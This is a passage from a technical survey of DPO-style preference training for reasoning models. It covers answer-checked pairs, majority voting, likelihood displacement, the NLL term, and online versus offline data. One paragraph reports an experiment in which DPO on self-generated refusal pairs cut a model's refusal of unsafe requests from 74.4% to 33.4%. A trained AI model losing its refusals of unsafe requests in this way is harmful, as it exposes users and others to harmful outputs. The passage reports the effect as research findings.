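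A second round also adds training data, which alone might explain the improvement. To test this, Pang and colleagues ran a single round with twice as many pairs. It reached 74.8%, compared with 78.0% for two rounds, so extra pairs from the original model account for only 1.7 points of the 4.9-point improvement. The rest depends on updating the model between rounds, though the test cannot separate the effect of newly written solutions from that of the new reference model.

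The incorrect solutions also contributed. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2%, about 8 points less than one round of preference training. SFT raised the probability of the incorrect solutions nearly as much as that of the correct ones.

Later work has reached much higher scores with much smaller models, mostly because the starting models are better. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) raised Mathstral-7B's score on MATH from 61.4% after SFT to 68.6%. Models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning gain less. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran several rounds of DPO on Qwen3-4B with 16 samples per problem, raising its average over five mathematics benchmarks from 55.2% to 57.8%.

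*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trains agents on logic problems whose answers an automatic solver can check. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while the DPO version solved another 25 and the SFT version another 8. DPO mainly made the models more reliable. At 27 billion parameters, it raised the rate of verified correct answers by 4.6 points. This is to be expected of outcome-based pairs in general, since a model must solve a problem at least once before it can supply its own chosen answer.

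### Problems that the model always or never solves

A preference pair needs one correct and one incorrect solution. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples contain both is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. For a problem that it solves either 2% or 98% of the time, this is 15% with eight samples and 45% with thirty.

Pang and colleagues added GSM8K's human-written solutions to the set of correct solutions, so problems that the model never solved still produced pairs. ARC has no written solutions, so they dropped the questions that the model never solved. For both datasets, they dropped problems that the model always solved.

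*HS-STaR* (2025) forms as many pairs as there are solutions in the smaller group, whether correct or incorrect. Eight samples that split evenly give four pairs, but a seven-to-one split gives only one. The method therefore estimates each problem's difficulty first and reallocates its sampling budget accordingly. *CoME* (2026), which trains agents for mobile devices, forms pairs whether the attempts are mixed, all correct or all incorrect. When all are correct, it pairs one with sound intermediate reasoning as the chosen answer with one containing invalid steps as the rejected answer. When all are incorrect, it uses the dataset's reference solution as the chosen answer.

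PACE, a method by Rao and colleagues, uses failed attempts differently. It draws only two solutions. If both are wrong, the model receives one of them with the known answer, looks for the error in the reasoning and writes a corrected version. Because the answer is supplied, the model could write reasoning that merely rationalises it. PACE therefore deletes the final answer from the corrected version and keeps that version only if the model reaches the right answer again from the reasoning alone. The corrected version becomes the chosen solution and the original becomes the rejected one.

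On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PACE averaged 22.2% over the five benchmarks, up from 17.9% before training. Ordinary pairs gave 21.7% with two samples per problem and 20.7% with sixteen. PACE's lead over the two-sample pairs is no larger than the standard deviation between runs, so the correction step may add little accuracy. The time saving is more certain, since PACE took about a fifth of the processing time needed with sixteen samples. SFT on the corrected solutions alone, without the failed ones, reduced accuracy to 11.0%.

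### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The program checks the final answer and ignores the reasoning, so some chosen solutions are lucky guesses. Rao and colleagues show why these accumulate on hard problems. Let α be the probability that the model reasons correctly and ε the probability that a faulty solution passes the check anyway. The share of faulty solutions among those that pass is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

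With ε = 0.05, a model that reasons correctly half the time has faulty reasoning in 5% of its accepted solutions. If it reasons correctly only 5% of the time, the share rises to 49%.

Rao and colleagues found a similar pattern when human experts rechecked accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of them faulty where two attempts were enough to produce both a success and a failure, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge, flagged only 7%, 10% and 13%, so filtering with such a judge would miss most of the faulty solutions.

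Rao and colleagues conclude that drawing many samples is counterproductive, but their evidence is mixed. Going from two samples to sixteen lowered accuracy by a point on Llama and raised it by a point on Qwen3-4B. When they trained Llama on exactly 5,000 pairs in every setting, all the scores were between 21.3% and 21.4%. In another test, they replaced the known answer with "0" for a fifth of the problems. The model produced a solution matching the false answer in 28% of cases with sixteen samples, compared with 4% with two. Yet after four rounds, the sixteen-sample model scored 19.1% and the two-sample model only 12.7%. More sampling admits more bad labels but also supplies more good pairs, which seem to have mattered more in this test.

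The way Pang and colleagues form pairs could increase the influence of lucky guesses. If only one sampled solution to a question reaches the correct answer, it is the chosen solution in every pair for that question, up to twenty on ARC. Most ARC questions have four options, so a random guess at one of these is correct a quarter of the time. Accuracy on ARC still improved.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much the correctness of the answers matters. They used Nemotron-4B to generate solutions to 3,500 problems, then trained Nemotron-8B with DPO on every combination of correct and incorrect solutions. The starting model scored 71.1% on mathematics. Training on the usual pairs, with a correct solution chosen and an incorrect one rejected, raised the score to 73.0%. Every combination improved on the starting model, including the reversed pairs, with the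 incorrect solution chosen. The worst combination, in which both solutions were incorrect, reached 71.9%.

Lee and colleagues infer that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. The reversed pairs are also hard to explain this way, since correct solutions are presumably better reasoned on average. Part of the gain may come from a general effect of DPO training that depends little on which solution is better.

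Their other experiment supports the explanation more directly. They took 16,500 pairs in which a stronger model wrote the chosen solution and a weaker one wrote the rejected solution, and had a language model rate the reasoning in each. Training on all the pairs gave a score of 60% on hard mathematics, and training on only the 5,000 with the largest difference in quality came within 0.65 points of that. The most consistently useful measure was step coherence, which is whether each step follows from the one before.

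Checking answers is weakest on yes-or-no questions, where a guess is right half the time. *LegalDrill* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a stronger teacher model write both answers in each pair for legal questions. An auditing model first describes the student's mistakes in general terms, such as ignoring the time frame when calculating a limitation period. The teacher then writes a rejected answer that makes the mistake and a chosen answer that corrects it. A filter keeps the pairs in which the student favours the flawed answer. With Qwen3-30B as teacher, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, improved from 79% to 96% on questions about consumer contracts. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's chosen answers, so the gain is not due to training on the pairs alone.

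### Pairs without known answers

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used a vote among the model's own solutions in place of a known answer. The model writes eight solutions to a problem. A solution with the most common final answer is chosen, and one with the rarest is rejected. The idea is that incorrect solutions tend to reach different answers, while correct ones agree. The method discards a problem if fewer than half of its solutions agree, and it weights each pair's loss by the gap in votes. If five solutions give 18, two give 20 and one gives 24, the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

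Two rounds of training on pairs picked by voting raised the Llama 3 8B base model's score on GSM8K from 41.2% to 63.9%. The method of Pang and colleagues, which uses the known answers, reached 64.3%. On MATH, voting raised the score from 14.5% to 19.7%, and the method of Pang and colleagues raised it to 20.3%. When Prasad and colleagues picked the pairs with a learned reward model instead of voting, the model scored 50.1% on GSM8K. Adding model-written problems labelled by vote to the problems with known answers raised the GSM8K score to 66.6%.

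A strict vote gives cleaner pairs but fewer of them. The table shows the effect on MATH after one round. The third column is the difference in accuracy between chosen and rejected solutions, which Prasad and colleagues measured with the known answers.

| Minimum share of votes | Pairs | Accuracy gap (points) | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,700 | 18 | 15.4 |
| 30% | 2,400 | 44 | 16.3 |
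| 50% | 1,800 | 57 | 17.4 |
| 70% | 700 | 68 | 14.8 |

Majority voting cannot detect mistakes that the model makes consistently, and training on votes makes the model more consistent whether it is right or wrong. Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight further samples at a higher temperature to find enough answers that differed from the majority. In the second round on GSM8K, single-answer accuracy rose by 2.9 points, but majority-vote accuracy fell from 71.5% to 71.1%. The model is therefore partly learning to produce the majority answer on its first attempt. It is also learning more than that, because the original model reached only 51.8% by voting.

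Programs are harder to vote on, since two correct ones can look completely different. Jiao and colleagues compare the programs' outputs instead. A language model generates inputs for a coding problem, several candidate programs run on each input, and the most common output becomes the expected one. These inputs and expected outputs form a set of tests that can score any program written for the problem.

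Many of these tests are wrong. When the model being trained supplied the candidate programs, 62.7% of the tests agreed with a program known to be correct. When GPT-4o supplied them, 82.4% did. If the errors in the first set were independent, a correct program would pass all ten of a problem's tests less than 1% of the time. Jiao and colleagues therefore require the chosen program to pass a minimum share of the tests, rather than all of them, and clearly more than the rejected program passes.

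On APPS, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 15.4% after SFT. Training on pairs from the dataset's own tests raised this to 16.9%, while training on pairs from the self-made tests raised it to 17.4%. Two more rounds with additional problems raised it to 19.1%. The self-made tests probably did better because there were about ten per problem instead of five, so fewer faulty programs passed. When Jiao and colleagues reduced them to the original number, the score fell to 14.8%, below the SFT model.

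The labels for mathematics came from two sources. Answers from GPT-4o accounted for 5.3 points of Mathstral's 7.2-point gain over SFT, and two rounds of labels from Mathstral's own votes added the other 1.9.

### Comparing verdicts and using graded scores

In *Forward versus Backward*, Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026) used two kinds of preference pair. Forward pairs contain the usual correct and incorrect solutions. In backward pairs, the model checks a proposed answer, and the chosen text is the one that reaches the right verdict, PASS or FAIL. They made both kinds from 2,000 GSM8K problems, sampling each problem up to five times, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each kind.

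| | Accuracy (%) | Correct answers wrongly rejected (%) | Own errors recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.1 | 13.4 | 67.8 |
| Forward pairs | 86.6 | 10.2 | 44.7 |
| Backward pairs | 83.6 | 4.3 | 46.3 |

Nikazad and Ramanujan interpret this as showing that forward training improves solving and backward training improves checking. The second claim is doubtful. After backward training the model was more inclined to say PASS, so it rejected fewer correct answers but also missed more of its own errors. Judging by the percentages, it rejected about 11% of all answers, down from 23%. Its rejections were more often justified (roughly 68% of them, up from 51%), but someone relying on it to catch mistakes would be worse off. Nikazad and Ramanujan also used small samples, testing the backward model on 250 problems and the other two on 350, so the forward model's lead in accuracy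 comes to about twelve problems.

Labels can also be graded. A binary label treats a solution with one arithmetic slip the same as one that makes no sense. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) used a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to score solutions from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The solution with the slip might score 0.5 and the nonsensical one 0.2. For each of 450 problems, a model wrote eight solutions using different strategies, such as working backwards from the goal. The first phase of training paired the best solution with each of the other seven, giving 3,150 pairs. The second phase used 2,680 pairs in which both solutions followed the same strategy. Most of these pairs consisted of an original solution and a repaired version.

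Mohsin and colleagues prove that, at the optimum, the gap in implicit reward between two solutions equals the gap in their scores. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so a solution that scores 0.3 higher should win only 57% of the time. If the higher-scoring solution is always the chosen one, plain DPO keeps widening the gap in implicit reward, as it does with a checker's labels. The scores then affect only which pairs enter the training data.

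An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model improved from 64.2% to 69.8% on DeepMath, which supplied some of the training problems. That gain reflects the strategies and the repairs as well as the graded scores. Mohsin and colleagues also compared their method with binary DPO by how often each won on held-out preference comparisons. With a quarter of the second-phase data, binary DPO led by 46.8% to 45.6%. With all of it, the graded method led by 58.9% to 56.4%. On HumanEval, a coding test, the graded method scored 79.2% and binary DPO 76.1%, a difference of about five problems out of 164. This advantage is modest, and the method brings back a learned scorer, which isn't needed when only the final answer is checked.

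## Why correct solutions can become less likely during training

In the worked example of DPO, the loss fell even though the correct solution became about seven times less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They apply the term to a whole dataset when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

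When a correct solution becomes less likely, other answers must become more likely, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. Most mathematics problems have many correct solutions, so a drop in the probability of one of them harms the model only when wrong solutions become more likely.

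### Gradient entanglement

Both solutions get their probabilities from the same weights, so an update aimed at one also changes the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out by how much. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. A DPO step moves the weights by $C(g_w - g_l)$, where $C$ is the learning rate times β times the pair's weighting factor. For a small step, the log-probabilities change by

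$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l \rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l \rangle$ is large when the same changes to the weights would raise the probability of both solutions. Yuan and colleagues call this coupling gradient entanglement.

Suppose that $g_w$ has norm 1, $g_l$ has norm 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. In units of $C$, the correct solution's log-probability changes by 1 − 1.6 = −0.6 and the incorrect one's by 1.6 − 4 = −2.4. Both solutions become less likely, but the margin grows by 1.8. The change in the margin is always $C\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which cannot be negative, but DPO does not guarantee that the correct solution becomes more likely or that the incorrect one becomes less likely.

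The correct solution loses probability whenever the cosine exceeds the ratio $\|g_w\| / \|g_l\|$, which is 0.5 here. This can happen only if the incorrect solution has the larger gradient. If the two norms were swapped, both solutions would become more likely, the correct one by 2.4 and the incorrect one by 0.6.

Yuan and colleagues found that the rejected answer often does have the larger gradient. Training contributes to this, because the incorrect solution's gradient tends to grow as DPO makes that solution less likely. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability, so it is larger for unlikely tokens. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw a matching pattern in a small Qwen model, where the chosen answers' log-probability rose slowly at first and then fell as the bracket in the first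 equation turned from positive to negative.

### Solutions that share most of their text

Two attempts at the same problem often share most of their wording. Suppose a correct and an incorrect solution differ only in one token in the middle, which is "60" in the correct solution and "50" in the incorrect one. Before that token, the words and their contexts are the same, so the two gradients cancel. At that token, training raises the probability of "60". After it, the same words follow in slightly different contexts.

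Yuan and colleagues assume that the model finds those later words more likely after the right number than after the wrong one. The incorrect copy then has larger gradients, so its downward push outweighs the upward push from the correct copy. If "60" and "50" start out equally likely, the differing token adds 1 unit to the correct solution's log-probability. If each later token has probability 0.9 in the correct solution and 0.8 in the incorrect one, with a single alternative taking the rest, each subtracts 0.02. Fifty shared tokens cancel the gain, and after 200 the correct solution has lost 3 units. The shared text after a mistake therefore causes the fall in log-probability, and a reasoning model may write a lot of it.

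Yuan and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short messages. The chosen answer became more likely when the two answers were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both answers continued with the same words. Its likelihood fell more when this shared ending was longer.

The effect can also occur without shared text. Razin and colleagues trained three larger models on a single prompt with one-token answers, and the chosen token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 in every run. The theory of Yuan and colleagues predicts a rise for one-token answers, but it assumes that the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed and only the last layer is trained. Razin and colleagues let the representation change, as it does in ordinary training.

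Nor does the amount of shared text predict the effect well. On chat data, Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits separating two answers did not identify the pairs that caused displacement. A score based on the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors from which it computes each next token, did. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

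$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score is the first bracketed term of the entanglement result, with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. Computing it takes one pass through the data and no training. Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores, and the subsets with higher scores always produced a larger fall in the likelihood of the chosen answers. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

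### Where the lost probability goes

When Razin and colleagues trained the OLMo-1B model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and that of "Yes" rose sharply. The geometry of the embeddings explains how this can happen. In a simplified example, each word is a single number on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. The update moves the model by "No" minus "Never", which is +1, or towards agreement. "Yes" therefore gains, "No" loses and "Never" loses most. Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, but the subtraction still removes what the two answers have in common, which can be what made the chosen answer right.

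The displacement was benign in other cases. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes".

Razin and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model wrote both answers in each pair, and for over 70% of the prompts both were refusals. After DPO, the share of requests it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. This resembles the "No" and "Never" example on a larger scale. Pairs made with an answer checker always differ in correctness, which should help, but the two solutions can still have very similar embeddings.

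For arithmetic, Jian and colleagues argue that the lost probability goes mainly to the answer the model already considered most likely. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" and trained the model on five correct and five incorrect ones, deliberately leaving out the most likely answer. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, but the omitted answer also gained. In practice, a model's most likely short answer would usually appear among its samples and, if wrong, be used as a rejected answer. The result is more worrying for long solutions, because even a large sample covers few of the possible mistakes.

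### Whether the fall is to be expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take a calmer view. If one samples answers from the reference model and averages their implicit rewards, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

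The average implicit reward starts at zero and must fall as soon as the policy moves away from the reference model, even when training goes well.

This average covers everything the reference model might write, good and bad. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the policy moved from 0.5 for each to 0.9 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". The log-ratios are 0.59 and −1.61, and they average −0.51, although "yes" became more likely. Rafailov and colleagues concede that the identity alone does not force the chosen answers down. They add that developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen answers. These answers are then typical of what the reference model writes, so their average must fall too. In a summarisation experiment, the implicit rewards of chosen answers fell after such fine-tuning and stayed above zero without it.

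The argument is weaker for solutions that a model samples and a program checks. A model that solves a problem half the time could, in principle, stop producing incorrect solutions and double the probability of every correct one. The average over all its samples would fall, as the identity requires, but no correct solution would become less likely. Displacement also occurs without the fine-tuning step. Razin and colleagues found it in base models, and Pang and colleagues found it when they applied plain DPO to Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K, though the fall was larger after fine-tuning on the correct solutions.

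So a fall in the log-probability of the chosen answers after SFT on them doesn't prove that something has gone wrong. But the identity doesn't show that the lost probability moves to useful answers, and Rafailov and colleagues warn that DPO may favour answers outside the data and overfit.

### Remedies

Most remedies that change the loss give the chosen gradient more weight relative to the rejected one. The table shows the effect of this reweighting in the example with norms 1 and 2 and cosine 0.8. All changes are for a single step, in units of $C$.

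| Weight on chosen gradient | Weight on rejected gradient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −0.60 | −2.40 | +1.80 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | −0.52 | −2.20 | +1.68 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.60 |

Keeping the correct solution from becoming less likely slows the growth of the margin. Yuan and colleagues propose setting the ratio of the weights to $\|g_l\| / \|g_w\|$, which is 2 here. This ratio always makes the correct solution more likely and the incorrect one less likely, or at worst leaves them unchanged.

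DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises the model only when the chosen solution has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Yuan and colleagues' form of the method subtracts $\lambda$ times the fall in log-probability from DPO's margin. In the original worked example, the correct solution's log-probability fell by 2 and the margin was 0.8. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.0 and the margin becomes −0.2. The loss is then 0.80, higher than the 0.69 at the start, so training would discourage the change. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the loss is only 0.44, so training would still favour the change.

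The NLL term that Pang and colleagues use is always active. It adds $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / |y_w|$ to the loss, with $\alpha$ = 1 in their experiments. The ratio of the chosen gradient's weight to the rejected one's then becomes

$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|\, \beta\, c}$$

where $c$ is DPO's weighting factor for the pair. For a solution of 200 tokens with β = 0.1, the ratio is 1.1 at the start, when $c$ = 0.5. It reaches 2 once the policy separates the pair well and $c$ has dropped to 0.05. For a solution of 8,000 tokens, it starts at only 1.0025. A value of $\alpha$ tuned on short word problems may therefore do very little for long chains of thought.

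Yuan and colleagues compared these losses on summaries of Reddit posts. Mistral 7B's log-probability for chosen answers fell under DPO but rose consistently under DPO-Positive and under three losses that include a term similar to negative log-likelihood (NLL).

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the weight of the rejected answer by multiplying its implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1. They prove that this leaves the chosen answer's log-probability higher than a DPO step would if the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities have a positive inner product on average. They also show that the margin between the two answers is then usually smaller. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of the test pairs they examined.

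Their results also suggest that the probability a model assigns to chosen answers is a poor guide to the model's quality. With $f$ = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen answers (which is higher when the model assigns their tokens lower probability) was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Yet on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 with this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both. Some other settings beat DPO, by at most about 0.2 points. Lowering $f$ to 0.5 made both models clearly worse. Yang and colleagues did not test reasoning.

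Jian and colleagues combine SFT and DPO in a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. At each step, a few trial updates estimate how low the SFT loss could go, and the main update includes a penalty for exceeding that level. A further penalty applies when the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the chosen answer's, which is the condition for the chosen answer's probability to fall. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 44.3% after SFT, 35.4% after SFT and DPO, and 49.3% with the bilevel method. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 50.5%, 49.6% and 54.4%. The SFT penalty directly raises the probability of chosen solutions, so a simpler NLL term might produce some of the same improvement.

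One can also change the data instead of the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals, but DPO on the filtered pairs raised refusals further. Discarding 95% of the pairs would be a serious loss in mathematics, where hard problems yield few pairs.

### The dispute over the NLL term

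Pang and colleagues found the NLL term decisive. The table shows their results after one round of training, in percentages of correct answers.

| | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6 | 12.5 | 77.8 |
| SFT on correct solutions | 65.2 | 16.8 | 79.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 12.4 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 10.5 | 83.5 |
| DPO with NLL term | 73.1 | 17.7 | 84.8 |

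The NLL term added 11.3 points on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH, but only 2.0 on ARC. On MATH, SFT alone came within a point of the combined loss, so the term may have helped mostly by teaching the model to imitate correct solutions. Imitation cannot fully explain the gain on GSM8K, where a model that had already gone through SFT on the same correct solutions reached 60.3% with plain DPO and 73.1% with the NLL term. There the term seems to have prevented damage during preference training.

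Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, found the opposite. They trained Gemma-1.1-7B to solve problems over several turns with the help of a Python interpreter. After three epochs of SFT on 510,000 examples, three rounds of DPO raised its GSM8K score from 77.5% to 83.9%. With the NLL term, the score was only 81.7%, and the best model came from the second round. On MATH, the term lowered the score from 51.2% to 49.5%.

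The term did raise the probability of correct solutions. Partway through the third round, their average log-probability was −126 with the term and −166 without it. However, the model trained without the term was more accurate. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the term made the model's solutions less varied, so the model had less to learn from in later rounds.

They then repeated the test with a model that had received only 100 steps of SFT. It started at 50.8% on GSM8K and reached 57.8% after one round of DPO, or 61.0% with the NLL term. On MATH, the term added 2.2 points. They conclude that the term helps when the starting model has not yet learned the task well. This fits Llama-2-70B-Chat, which had no special training in mathematics before Pang and colleagues used it. However, the two tests differed in the number of rounds as well as in the amount of SFT, so the harm could also come from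 repeated rounds.

Training intensity may matter as much. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps per round at a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Xiong and colleagues used 4 × 10⁻⁷ and usually got their best model within 600 steps. When they tried 10⁻⁶, the model's reasoning collapsed after a few steps. More and larger updates on the same pairs allow more displacement, so the NLL term has more to correct.

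For the same reason, freshly generated solutions should reduce the need for the NLL term. The incorrect ones are still fairly likely when the model trains on them, and their gradients are smaller. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines its DPO loss without this term. Training with that loss on new solutions generated at every step raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 47.4% to 58.7%. Large gains are therefore possible without the term, though the result doesn't show what the term would have added. Fresh data cannot be the only factor, because the same model reached 53.7% with solutions generated once beforehand, whereas plain DPO gave Pang and colleagues no gain on MATH.

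The findings are compatible if the NLL term both teaches the task and counteracts displacement. It should then help most when the starting model is weak, the learning rate is high or training continues for long on old solutions. With a well-trained model, small updates and fresh data, the term has little to correct, and the loss of variety it causes may outweigh its benefit. A test would vary the amount of SFT, the learning rate and the age of the data separately on one model, with and without the term.

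## Fixed preference data compared with freshly generated data

Training methods differ in how recently the model generated the answers it learns from. In offline training, the model generates all of them before training begins. In online training, the current policy generates new answers for every update. In semi-online training, a copy of the model called the generator writes the answers and receives the policy's latest weights every $s$ updates. Online training is the case $s = 1$, and offline training corresponds to an infinite $s$. The rounds that Pang and colleagues used, with up to 5,000 updates each, amount to semi-online training with a very large $s$.

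### What old answers leave out

The DPO loss contains only the stored answers, so it does not directly constrain the probability of any other answer. Suppose a model can respond to a problem in three ways: it can solve it correctly, make a sign error or misread the question. The dataset holds one pair, with the correct solution as the preferred answer and the sign error as the rejected one. The table shows two policies that training could produce.

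| | Correct | Sign error | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Policy A | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Policy B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Policies A and B both make the correct solution 30 times as likely as the sign error, so they have exactly the same DPO loss, but A is right 90% of the time and B only 30%. Policy B now mostly misreads the question, and no stored pair contains that mistake. If B wrote new answers, about 70% would contain the misreading and a checker would reject them. Training on the resulting pairs would then make the misreading less likely.

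Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this argument precise with the idea of coverage. The reference model covers a policy well if no answer is much more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Global coverage means that one constant $C$ bounds this ratio for every possible policy:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

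If the implicit reward has an average squared error of ε on answers sampled from the reference model, then under global coverage DPO's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Without global coverage, a policy whose implicit reward has the same error can still be arbitrarily bad, because it can move probability to answers that the reference model never generates.

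Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs less data coverage than preference optimisation on fixed data. It computes the KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy. If the reward's absolute value is at most $R$, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R/\beta$, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20.

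Real language models give every text some probability, so global coverage formally holds. But the thousand-token answer in the first section has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²³, so a policy that always wrote it would need a $C$ of 2 × 10²². A guarantee with a constant this large is useless in practice. The guarantee for online training can also be loose, because a modest KL divergence still allows very large probability ratios on individual answers.

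Song and colleagues tested a partial remedy: adding a KL penalty to DPO, measured on new, unlabelled answers. On Reddit summaries, the penalty raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered its KL divergence from 69 to 49. But after chat training, Llama 3 8B scored 73.8% on GSM8K with the penalty and 73.6% without it, both below the starting model's 74.9%. Limiting drift was therefore not enough to improve mathematics, at least when the preference pairs came from chat.

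Their theory covers reinforcement learning with a reward model but not online DPO, which Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In their analysis, a large enough batch moves the policy closer to the best one, so its next answers cover the best policy better and the next batch is more informative. To come within a distance ε of the best policy, online DPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to $\ln(1/\epsilon)$, while any method restricted to the initial policy's answers needs one proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, these factors are 4.6 and 10,000. The proof assumes a simple linear model and noisy Bradley–Terry labels, so it does not apply directly to a checker that always prefers the correct solution.

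Even with fresh answers, preference training can only use what the learner produces, as the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out.

### Whether fresh answers add information

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that coverage explains the whole advantage of online training. In the usual pipeline, the reward model that labels the new answers learned about preferences only from the stored pairs, so its labels add no information that the pairs lacked. Swamy and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, training through a reward model and training directly on the pairs lead to the same policy. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions.

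Their experiments nevertheless favoured online training. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO with identical settings for the offline and online versions so that only the data differed. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original pairs picked the best and the worst. With GPT-4o as judge, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO. It also improved a policy that had already gone through offline DPO. When they reduced the amount of preference data, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points.

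They then tested several explanations. Labelling new answers to nearly three times as many prompts barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that more samples make the optimisation easier. Both versions had the same regularisation, so a failure to stay near the reference model could not be the whole cause.

They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then looks only for policies that are best under such a rule. Offline DPO has to learn the policy, which is more complicated, directly from the preference pairs. If they are right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. With two-word summaries, online DPO gained only about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the reward counted words shared with a human-written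 summary, which a model can judge only if it knows that summary.

The first test doesn't distinguish well between the two theories. There are far fewer plausible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. The second test's result is harder to explain by coverage.

The objection about information does not apply to mathematics with an answer checker. The stored pairs do not contain the known answer, so checking each new solution adds evidence. Checking a final answer is also much easier than solving the problem. Both theories therefore predict that training on fresh solutions should help reasoning models.

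### Varying the age of the answers

Lanchantin and colleagues tested this by changing $s$ while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath, a collection of competition problems. For each problem, they paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one and skipped the problem if either kind was missing. They compared DPO with GRPO, which in their version generated new answers for every update. The table gives percentages of correct answers, with standard errors in brackets.

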